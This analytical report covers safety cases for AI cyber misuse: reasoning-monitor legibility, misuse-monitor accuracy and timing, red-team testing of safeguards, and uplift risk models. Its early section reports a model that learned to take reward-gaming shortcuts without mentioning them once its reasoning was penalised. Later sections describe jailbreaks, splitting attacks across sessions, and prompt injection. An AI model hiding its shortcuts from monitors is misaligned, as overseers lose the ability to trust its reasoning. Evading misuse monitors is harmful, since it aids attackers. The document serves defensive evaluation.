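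Other pressures could make reasoning either less or more readable. Long reasoning is expensive, so companies have a reason to reward shorter text, which Schulz warns could produce a private shorthand. He also notes that developers typically penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits visible drift. DeepSeek penalised an early version of its R1 model for mixing languages. According to Sullivan and Koller, its reasoning became more readable but its performance fell.

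Penalising what a model admits in its reasoning is riskier. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

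- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure reflects real shortcuts, a run that began with 100 shortcuts, 11 of them unmentioned, ended with 126, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who judged the training by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought it was working. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often. Google now gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A penalty on discussing intrusions could similarly weaken a cyber monitor by removing the words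 it relies on, while leaving M just as able to attack.

The effect depends on how strong the training pressure is. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, reported that adding a monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the pressure was low. But strong pressure can defeat a reasoning monitor completely. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that training harmed monitorability in some earlier experiments but not in others. A safety case should therefore state whether any reward depended on the written reasoning and include legibility results from before and after training. Emmons and colleagues advise against using their scores as a training target, because a model could learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more transparent.

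### What developers disclose

An outside reviewer has to rely largely on what the developer publishes. Davies and Bearman propose five conditions that must all hold for monitoring written reasoning to work, and an indicator for each.

| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Third-party access | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
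| People can read it | Naturalness | Average legibility on the 0–4 scale, for several types of task |
| It reflects the actual computation | Faithfulness | Results of several tests, before and after the later stages of training |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
| Reading it helps | Monitoring uplift | Monitor performance with actions only, reasoning only and both |

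Monitoring uplift is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the model's reasoning, and is unrelated to cyber uplift. In the three-part case, the first condition belongs mainly to the restricted incapability argument, the second to the illegibility argument, and the last two to the monitoring argument. The third condition is split between the restricted incapability and illegibility arguments. Tests of whether the model needed the text support the former, and the rewording test for hidden encoding supports the latter.

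Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative each would be and whether outsiders could verify it. Training pressure on the reasoning got the top mark for informativeness but the lowest for verifiability, so they left it out. A reviewer would therefore have to rely on the developer's word about this pressure, which Davies and Bearman consider the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning.

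The audit covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three fully disclosed monitoring uplift and got a partial mark on every other indicator. A partial mark can mean that a company reported on only one type of task, used only one method, or published summaries instead of raw data.

Anthropic reports legibility, monitor performance and how often its models' reasoning is unfaithful. It consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models. It has said it would generally try to share design details with outside evaluators when those details are highly relevant to risk. OpenAI was the first to include monitoring uplift in a standard model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and later disclosed the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. It also reports some faithfulness tests and how monitors perform with different kinds of access.

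Google DeepMind is the only one of the three to report legibility in the form Davies and Bearman recommend. It described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Its safety reports do not systematically cover faithfulness. Google also found that, after allowing for length, Argon has no more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is not very reassuring, because Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this ability than any current model. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when it was released, because the test did not yet exist.

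The companies define and measure these properties differently, so a reviewer cannot rank their models from the published figures. Davies and Bearman want evaluators with deeper access to repeat the audit. An illegibility argument about cyber misuse would still have a gap, because a developer could fully disclose all five indicators without reporting how often the model succeeds at an attack when its reasoning is unreadable.

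## Arguing that monitoring catches misuse in time

A monitoring argument covers harmful work that the hypothetical model M is able to do and that leaves traces a monitor can read. It rests on four claims:

- The monitor sees all the traffic through which M could help an attacker.
- It recognises harmful use.
- It raises few enough false alarms for the developer to act on them.
- The developer's response stops the attack before serious harm.

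Small weaknesses in these claims add up. Suppose 98% of harmful sessions pass through the monitor, it flags 95% of those, and the developer stops 90% of the flagged attacks in time. The developer then stops about 84% of all attacks (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90), and about 16 in every 100 go ahead. A more sensitive monitor flags more attacks, but it also flags more innocent customers. The longer queue of alerts slows the response, which can reduce the share of flagged attacks stopped in time.

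The first claim depends more on how the developer sells M than on how good the monitor is. M might be available through an app, an API and several cloud providers, and the developer may have promised some customers not to keep their data. The safety case should list these channels and state which monitor covers each. Monitoring can't detect what attackers do with M's answers on their own computers.

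### What a monitor can watch

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The purpose the user states | A purpose the user conceals |
| Outputs | Working attack code | Whether the code is for a crime or an authorised test |
| Written reasoning | Plans that the output leaves out | Anything the model leaves out, misreports or writes unreadably |
| Tool actions | What M did, and to which system | Whether the system's owner agreed |
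| One account over time | Requests that add up to an attack | Work divided among several accounts |
| Many accounts together | Related work by apparently separate users | Pieces of an attack that have little in common |

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some of them, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of these tasks, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%. Both could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

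Other transcripts contain a prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants an instruction in an email or web page and the agent obeys it. The monitor that read the whole conversation for harmful intent could barely distinguish these from harmless ones. Another monitor read the same text but judged only the agent's actions. It caught more than 99% of the injections and did only about one percentage point worse than the first monitor on the split-up tasks.

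Users can lie about their purpose, but M still has to do the work, which is a good reason to base a misuse monitor on M's actions. OpenAI's honeypot test of GPT-6 Astra also supports monitoring actions, because some successful attacks contained tool calls but no reasoning text.

### Why attackers and defenders look alike

A monitor that sees every action may still be unable to distinguish crime from legitimate security testing, because penetration testers and criminals ask a model for the same help. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the version of its model it released to the public in June 2026.

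| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
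| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic explains that in the second category, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with what authorisation. The request shows neither, and if a user claims to have a contract, neither M nor its monitor can check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A monitor should therefore not treat the model's compliance as a sign that the request is legitimate.

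Anthropic handles the uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifier's boundary to allow only requests that look clearly safe, which deliberately blocks some harmless work. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The cyber classifiers should block phishing that delivers malware, but fraud and social engineering without malware are outside their scope. Separate classifiers block some out-of-scope uses. A safety case for Fable 5 could not rely on the cyber classifiers alone for one of the pathways listed for M, in which a fraud gang sends personalised phishing messages.

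A policy decision can also change coverage. Fable 5.1 allows users at every access level to search source code for vulnerabilities. A reviewer who sees only the classifier's accuracy would not notice such a change, because the classifier can enforce a looser rule just as accurately.

### What false alarms do at scale

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In an illustrative case, M's service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor detects 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

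| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,100 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,900 |

The share of alerts that are genuine is

dπ ÷ (dπ + f(1 − π))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of sessions that are harmful. Here it comes to 0.94%, or fewer than one alert in a hundred. For half the alerts to be genuine at the same detection rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 105,000.

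Whether this is good enough depends on what the developer does with an alert. Blocking a single reply is a mild response, and the monitor would interrupt only one harmless session in a thousand. An even milder response is to have a less capable model answer instead, as Claude Opus 4.8 does when the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the average trigger rate at less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers other topics besides cybersecurity and includes correct triggers, so it is not a false-alarm rate. On a service the size of M's, 5% would be 500,000 sessions a day, which no company could review by hand. A company can tolerate that many triggers only because most affected customers still get a useful answer.

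Human review costs much more. At ten minutes each, 10,100 alerts would take about 1,680 hours to review, or a full working day for 210 people. They would find 95 harmful sessions. Reviewers who see about a hundred false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

Bans require the strongest evidence. If every session came from a different account, banning on a single alert would block about 105 innocent customers for each attacker. A customer with 1,000 harmless sessions a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in that year, if false alarms were independent. A developer therefore needs several alerts, or a person's confirmation, before it closes an account.

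The usual remedy is a second, more careful monitor that reads only the flagged sessions. If it confirmed 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, about 86 of the remaining 186 alerts would be genuine, and a small team could review them all. However, overall detection would fall from 95% to about 86%. The calculation also assumes that the second monitor does not repeat the first one's mistakes, but both might flag an authorised penetration test as misuse.

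A real developer would not know that there were 100 harmful sessions. If there were 10,000, about half of the same monitor's alerts would be genuine. The developer also could not find the five missed sessions by checking a random sample of unflagged traffic, because a sample of 10,000 sessions would contain an average of 0.005 of them. Measuring the detection rate therefore requires a test in which people prepare harmful transcripts and count how many the monitor catches.

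### How many test transcripts are enough

If a monitor's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent harmful transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test without a single miss supports the claim that the miss rate is below p, at 95% confidence, when that chance is no more than 5%. This gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate below 5%, n is 59. For a miss rate below 1%, it is 299.

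| Claim, at 95% confidence | Transcripts needed with no misses | Transcripts needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The developer has to choose the number of transcripts before the test. If it keeps adding transcripts until the result looks good, the confidence level no longer holds.

The transcripts also have to be independent. Suppose a red team writes 20 attacks and rewords each one 15 times. The test then has 300 transcripts, but if the monitor treats all versions of an attack alike, it has only 20 independent results. If the monitor catches all of them, the test supports a miss rate below about 14%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent results would support.

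A perfect result on 299 independent transcripts applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test. Attackers who adapt notice which attempts fail, try something else, and keep what works. If M's monitor missed 1% of all possible approaches, an attacker who found one of them could use it every time and share it with others. For those attackers, the miss rate would be close to 100%, even though the test result was correct. Testing another thousand transcripts from the same source would not help. Red teams that know the monitor and can adapt to it provide better evidence. The time they take to get past it is a separate measurement.

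Figures for a single jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, have the same limit. In June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were under US export controls because of one such jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic closed one known gap, but it does not give the detection rate for the next technique.

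Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that covers some of what a miss rate leaves out. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Two jailbreaks could each account for one miss in a test of 300, but one might work on a single kind of task and the other on nearly all of them. A safety case should therefore describe each miss in addition to reporting the number of misses.

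### Attacks spread over sessions and accounts

Most monitors assess one conversation at a time, so they can miss an attack whose parts each look harmless. This has already happened in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets around the world, and the company identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while the sessions are still running. "Stateful" means that it remembers earlier traffic. It works in four steps:

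1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second program converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, so that several moderately suspicious ones can together trigger a review.
4. When a request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough evidence, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

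The monitor compares each conversation only with the centre of each cluster, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would take too long on a busy service. It also rarely runs the last step, so it adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid attacks on 50 practice cyber tasks among harmless conversations, and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. The standard monitor they compared it with used the same language model, so the comparison shows the benefit of memory.

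| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor was clearly better at every setting. At the same 85% detection rate, it refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations. It also caught attacks roughly 30% earlier.

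However, these rates would be hard to use on a large service. At 1.47%, M's service would refuse about 147,000 harmless sessions a day. The test also had one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones, while the illustrative example has one for every 100,000. The benefit of memory shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the experiment does not show how much would remain at that scale. An attack also counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, but a refusal on one account does not necessarily stop the attack from continuing on others. Brown and colleagues state that their monitor does not solve the problem.

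The monitor also did better than expected against repeated attacks. Six red-teamers who could see how it worked attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user identities. Because they reused variations of the same attempts, the monitor could recognise repeated jailbreaks even when they changed accounts, and it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up. It caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which they tried to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. By the sample-size rule, catching all 29 would support a miss rate below about 10% if the sessions were independent, but they probably weren't, because the same six people were learning from each attempt.

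The main lesson for a safety case is that a monitor can detect trial and error. An attacker who needs many attempts leaves many traces, which the developer can use if it keeps them and compares them across accounts. This requires retaining and linking customers' conversations, so the developer has to explain how the practice fits with its privacy promises.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A detection rate usually counts an alarm at any point as a success, even after the attacker has the stolen files. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one of their examples, at message 25 an agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 71 would come too late to prevent the theft, while an alarm at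 message 1 would stop a customer who had not yet received any harmful help.

A good monitor should maximise

P(t* ∈ W | harmful), subject to P(any alarm | harmless) ≤ α

where t* is the message that raises the first alarm, W is the harm window and α is the largest acceptable false-alarm rate. They set α at 10%. For tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests, four of the monitors gave these results:

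| Monitor | Harmful conversations flagged | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the current message only | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges intent | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the agent's actions | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes suspicious passages, then scores them | 93% | 50% |

The last column understates how useful the monitoring would be in a misuse case. Nearly all the alarms outside the window came too early, and an attack that is stopped early does no harm. When Pramod and colleagues also accepted alarms up to four messages before the window, the share that counted rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

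Early alarms are still hard to act on. In a sample of 21, most concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. A developer could reasonably watch such a session more closely, but would struggle to justify closing the account. If it waits for stronger evidence, it risks acting too late to prevent the misuse.

The 10% limit is also far too high for a large service, since it would allow a million false alarms a day on M's service. A stricter threshold would catch fewer attacks. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same data they used for the results. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the share inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

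With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also raised an alarm in 28–48% of conversations where the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed. That is right for a monitor used only to interrupt. But if a monitor also tracks accounts over time, a refused request for ransomware is useful evidence about the customer, and the developer could record it without interrupting.

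The benchmark gives only indirect evidence about cyberattacks. It covers harmful tasks in general, one AI model wrote all the agents' replies, and AI raters marked where the harm began in the split-up tasks. The researchers add that good results do not show how a monitor would perform against an intentional adversary.

A developer can apply the idea of a harm window to each pathway by measuring it in hours. Monitoring works only if

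time to detect + time to respond < time to serious harm

with all three measured from the start of the attack. When Claude Code solved the challenges from RAND's trial, each one took less than an hour. If M's monitor needed 20 minutes to raise an alarm on a similar attack and a reviewer looked at it four hours later, the attack would be over. On such a pathway, the service has to pause the session automatically and let a person decide afterwards. An intruder who spends three weeks exploring a hospital network leaves more time for review, but may give the monitor fewer obvious signs.

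If M has already given an attacker working exploit code, the attacker can continue after the developer closes their account. For pathways where a single answer completes the hardest step, the monitor must check each output and block any harmful output before the user receives it.

### Reducing what the monitor has to do

A developer can make monitoring easier by deciding in advance who may do risky work. Through Project Glasswing, run with the US government, Anthropic gives selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to its Mythos models. Organisations can now also apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue serves the same purpose for Astra.

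Vetting establishes who is asking and whether they have permission, which a request alone does not show. It also lets the developer apply a simpler rule to everyone else. The public monitor can block both penetration testers and attackers without having to distinguish between them, and direct testers to the vetted programme.

Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 daily false alarms on M's service come from security professionals, and that all of them move to a vetted programme. The public monitor would then raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside its 95 true ones. Roughly one alert in twelve would be genuine, instead of one in a hundred, which reviewers could handle much more easily. In practice, some professionals would not apply or would not qualify. Independent researchers and small organisations may find it hardest to prove who they are, so part of the burden falls on defenders.

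The vetted programme needs its own monitoring argument. It has far fewer users, so the developer can know what work each one is supposed to do and investigate anything unusual. But each missed attack could be more serious, because the model refuses less. The developer has to allow for impostors, stolen accounts, dishonest employees and prompt injection, in which a trustworthy customer's agent follows an outsider's instructions. Checking the customer's identity does not help against prompt injection, so the developer still has to monitor what the agent does.

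Developers can also restrict what a product does. Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to all its Enterprise customers, runs on Mythos 5.1 but only scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Customers get some of the defensive benefit without having an open-ended conversation with the model. This gives the monitor a narrower range of normal behaviour to learn. An attacker might still submit someone else's code.

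### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic's published descriptions of its cyber classifiers give more comparisons between models than evidence of a general miss rate. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyber tasks. It reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more readily than Opus 5's. It also found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level of its severity scale. The company separately tests how much harmful use the safeguards cover and how well they resist deliberate attack, and a reviewer needs both results.

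In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

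Unlike the six-week delay in Johnson's headline, the pause on releases depends on the misuse classifiers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the delay applied to the pretraining of a future model and was mainly meant to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

The passage Johnson quotes does not specify the standard, so an outsider cannot tell whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, raised too many false alarms or were too vulnerable to deliberate attempts to defeat them. Each problem would need a different remedy. For example, a wider safety margin could reduce missed attacks but would increase false alarms.

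Anthropic had made Fable 5.2 available to everyone on 9 November, three weeks before the essay appeared. The two decisions are compatible, because the same miss rate becomes more dangerous as a model improves. If 5% of harmful sessions get past the monitor, the damage depends on what the model can help those users do. A developer therefore cannot reuse a monitoring argument for a stronger model just because the monitor still catches 95% of harmful sessions.

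## Turning safeguard tests into an estimate of risk

A monitor that catches 95% of harmful sessions may deter nearly every attacker or almost none, depending on how much time each failure takes and how long attackers are willing to keep trying, so a detection rate alone is not an estimate of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a developer could link the two by measuring the delay that safeguards cause, then estimating how many attackers would give up because of it. Such measurement is useful because, as the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, a developer that can set thresholds on measured effectiveness can make its release decisions transparent.

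The attackers in this safety case are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The model is already capable enough to help them, so the case cannot rely on an incapability argument and depends on the safeguards instead.

### Measuring the delay

The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the pathway. Threat experts write the requests and withhold them from the people building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. A red team then tries to get the model to fulfil the requests. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer plots the number of fulfilled requests against the time each tester has spent.

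Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them a bonus for success, and drop those who do much worse than the rest, so that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. The contractors should not own shares in the developer, because they would then profit from a release that their success could block. A public bounty programme adds variety. Testers can also start with the easiest requests, which real attackers often cannot do, so the test errs towards overestimating the risk.

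Banning testers' accounts would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. The main evaluation therefore leaves accounts open, but notifies testers each time they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

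Suppose a tester needs 12 days to get 60 requests past the safeguards on the hypothetical model M, and would have lost six accounts to bans. If each new account takes three days, the bans add 18 days. The total delay is 30 days, or half a day per request.

The test also has to account for security updates. The developer in the paper updates its safeguards every 24 hours to close newly discovered weaknesses. A tester who found a weakness could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update, while the paper assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than three fulfilled requests a day. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests. It then combines the testers' results into one curve and extrapolates that curve to longer periods.

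### From delay to risk

The uplift model compares three situations: no AI assistant (A_none), an assistant without safeguards (A_pre), and the same assistant with safeguards (A_post). Uplift is the difference between two risks:

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

The risk in any of the three situations is the expected damage per year:

R(A) = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p_A(t) f_T(t) dt

The symbols have these meanings:

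- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- t is the time an attacker invests in an attempt.
- T is that time treated as a random quantity, and f_T(t) is its probability density, which describes how attackers differ in patience.
- p_A(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds in situation A if the attacker invests time t.

The integral is therefore the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. Experts estimate a, D, f_T and p_none, and use tests of the unprotected model to estimate p_pre. The developer obtains p_post by shifting p_pre in time:

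p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of the attacker's requests that have been fulfilled, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to reach r. An attacker with r fulfilled requests has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but takes E(r) longer to reach r with them.

The paper's formula for R(A_none) contains p_pre, apparently a misprint for p_none, which its definitions call for. Taken literally, the formula would use the unprotected assistant as the baseline, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the uplift negative.

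### A worked example

Suppose an attack needs 60 requests and novices make six a day, so it takes ten days with an unprotected M. With the half-day delay per request, it takes 40 days. Without AI, it takes 100 days. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an attempt succeeds if and only if the attacker lasts that long.

Attackers make 100 attempts a year. Their patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, so the share who keep trying for at least t days is e^(−t/20).

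| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 0.7% | about 1 |
| M without safeguards | 10 | 60.7% | about 61 |
| M with safeguards | 40 | 13.5% | about 14 |

M's uplift is about 60 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 13 with them. If each success does $1 million of damage, the remaining uplift is about $13 million of damage a year. The misprinted formula would have given 14 minus 61, which would mean 47 fewer successful attacks than in a world without AI.

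If someone finds a way to remove the delay entirely, E(r) becomes zero and successes return to 61 a year. The first weeks would be worse than that average because attackers who were already partway through would keep their progress and work four times as fast, so many would finish at about the same time. In this example, about seven attacks would succeed in the first 30 days, compared with about one in a month with the delay in place.

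### Responding after release

The number of people looking for weaknesses grows once a model is public, so a result from before release can become outdated. Clymer and colleagues therefore add three policies:

1. The developer releases the model only if its estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. It continues testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available. The red team can search for months, and can look for weaknesses that other people have made public.
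3. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

A simulation tested whether responding within a month is fast enough. In the simulation, misuse attempts begin at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak appears, meaning a method that makes the assistant answer as if it had no safeguards. Risk then climbs and crosses the threshold three months later, so a developer that responds within one month would have two months to spare.

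The three-month margin depends on the simulation's example parameters and on the assumption that the jailbreak does not change how often people attempt attacks. That assumption is doubtful because a well-publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. In the worked example, the rate would pass a limit of 20 successes a year on the first day.

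The finished safety case rests on three claims. The first is that the model can raise risk above the threshold only through the pathway the developer has analysed. The second is that risk on that pathway stays below the threshold while the safeguards work and the developer follows its policies. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place. The first claim is hard to support for cyber misuse, where even a short list of pathways includes phishing, intrusion and zero-day exploits. A developer would need a separate set of requests and a separate uplift model for each.

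### Six assumptions applied to cyberattacks

The paper is meant to apply to any misuse, but its definitions refer to "PPP synthesis" attempts and its evidence is about pathogen development. Some of its six assumptions suit slow laboratory work better than hacking. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the assumptions are false, but maintain that a developer can make all of them conservative.

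| Assumption | Difficulty for cyber misuse |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | Some attacks take hours |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | Agents make extra attempts cheap |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share methods, and many targets run the same software |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It can also increase the number of victims and the damage |
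| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They can take a blocked step to another model |
| Attackers need only a fixed number of requests per day | An agent can make far more than a person typing |

The worked example breaks the first assumption, because the attack takes only ten days without safeguards. Real cases can be much faster. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, relay Anthropic's account of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, or roughly one every two days. Under the paper's definition, an effort of two days would not count as an attempt.

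Safeguards that work by adding delay also do little against an attack that needs few requests. If an attacker needs only two answers from M and everything else in the example stays the same, the safeguards add one day, and successful attacks fall from about 98 a year to 94. The safeguards would prevent only about one in twenty of these attacks, compared with more than three-quarters of the 60-request attacks.

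Low-cost repetition affects both the number of attempts and the damage. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, so they can be effective without being expert hackers. If everyone who completed the 60 requests could reuse the resulting tool against 50 companies, the 14 successes in the example would become 700 break-ins. The risk estimate would include the extra victims only if the developer counted them in D.

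Dependence between attempts affects the worst year more than the average. An average of 14 successes a year could mean about 14 every year, or it could mean that nearly all 100 attempts succeed in one year out of seven, when someone publishes a jailbreak, and almost none succeed in the other six. The expected damage is the same, but a government preparing for a crisis would want to know which it faced.

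Time may also be the wrong measure of effort when an agent does the work, because an attacker can leave it running overnight and pay only for computation. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents at different spending limits, and counts a challenge as solved only if the cost of model use stayed within the limit. A developer could adapt the uplift model by replacing attackers' patience with the money they are willing to spend, and delay with the extra cost that safeguards impose.

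The paper excludes skilled attackers and only requires the red team to be better than novices. Suppose a state-backed team has the same task but an average patience of 200 days. Out of 100 attempts, about 61 would succeed without AI, 95 with an unprotected M and 82 with the safeguards on. The safeguards would remove well under half of the uplift, even if the team were no better than a novice at getting past them.

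Clymer and colleagues concede several of these points. They consider their safety case hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also warn that representative requests are hard to write when a pathway has many routes to harm. For malware, they suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or look especially harmless, reasoning that a user who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

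### Models built for cyberattacks

Other researchers have built models that treat repetition and attacker skill directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected annual damage for each of their nine attack scenarios as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

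The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The chance of success in each is the product of the probabilities of completing each necessary step, given success at the step before. Where an attacker can try two techniques and needs only one to work, the calculation uses the chance that at least one succeeds. If the techniques have independent chances of 30% and 20%, that chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

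*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method, in which experts estimate how each term would change if a model could solve particular benchmark tasks. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. No single term explained most of the increase across all the scenarios, which counts against the assumption that AI affects risk only by saving time.

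However, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. They suggest that future versions multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The safeguard evaluation could provide evidence for that probability if the developer measures it separately for each pathway and type of attacker.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) already includes such a factor. It multiplies the harm from unrestricted public access by an exposure value that depends on the form of release and the attacker's skill. For a service limited to vetted customers, the value ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled attackers to 0.09 for states, because a state can pose more convincingly as a legitimate customer. For a downloadable model, the value is 2, twice that for public access.

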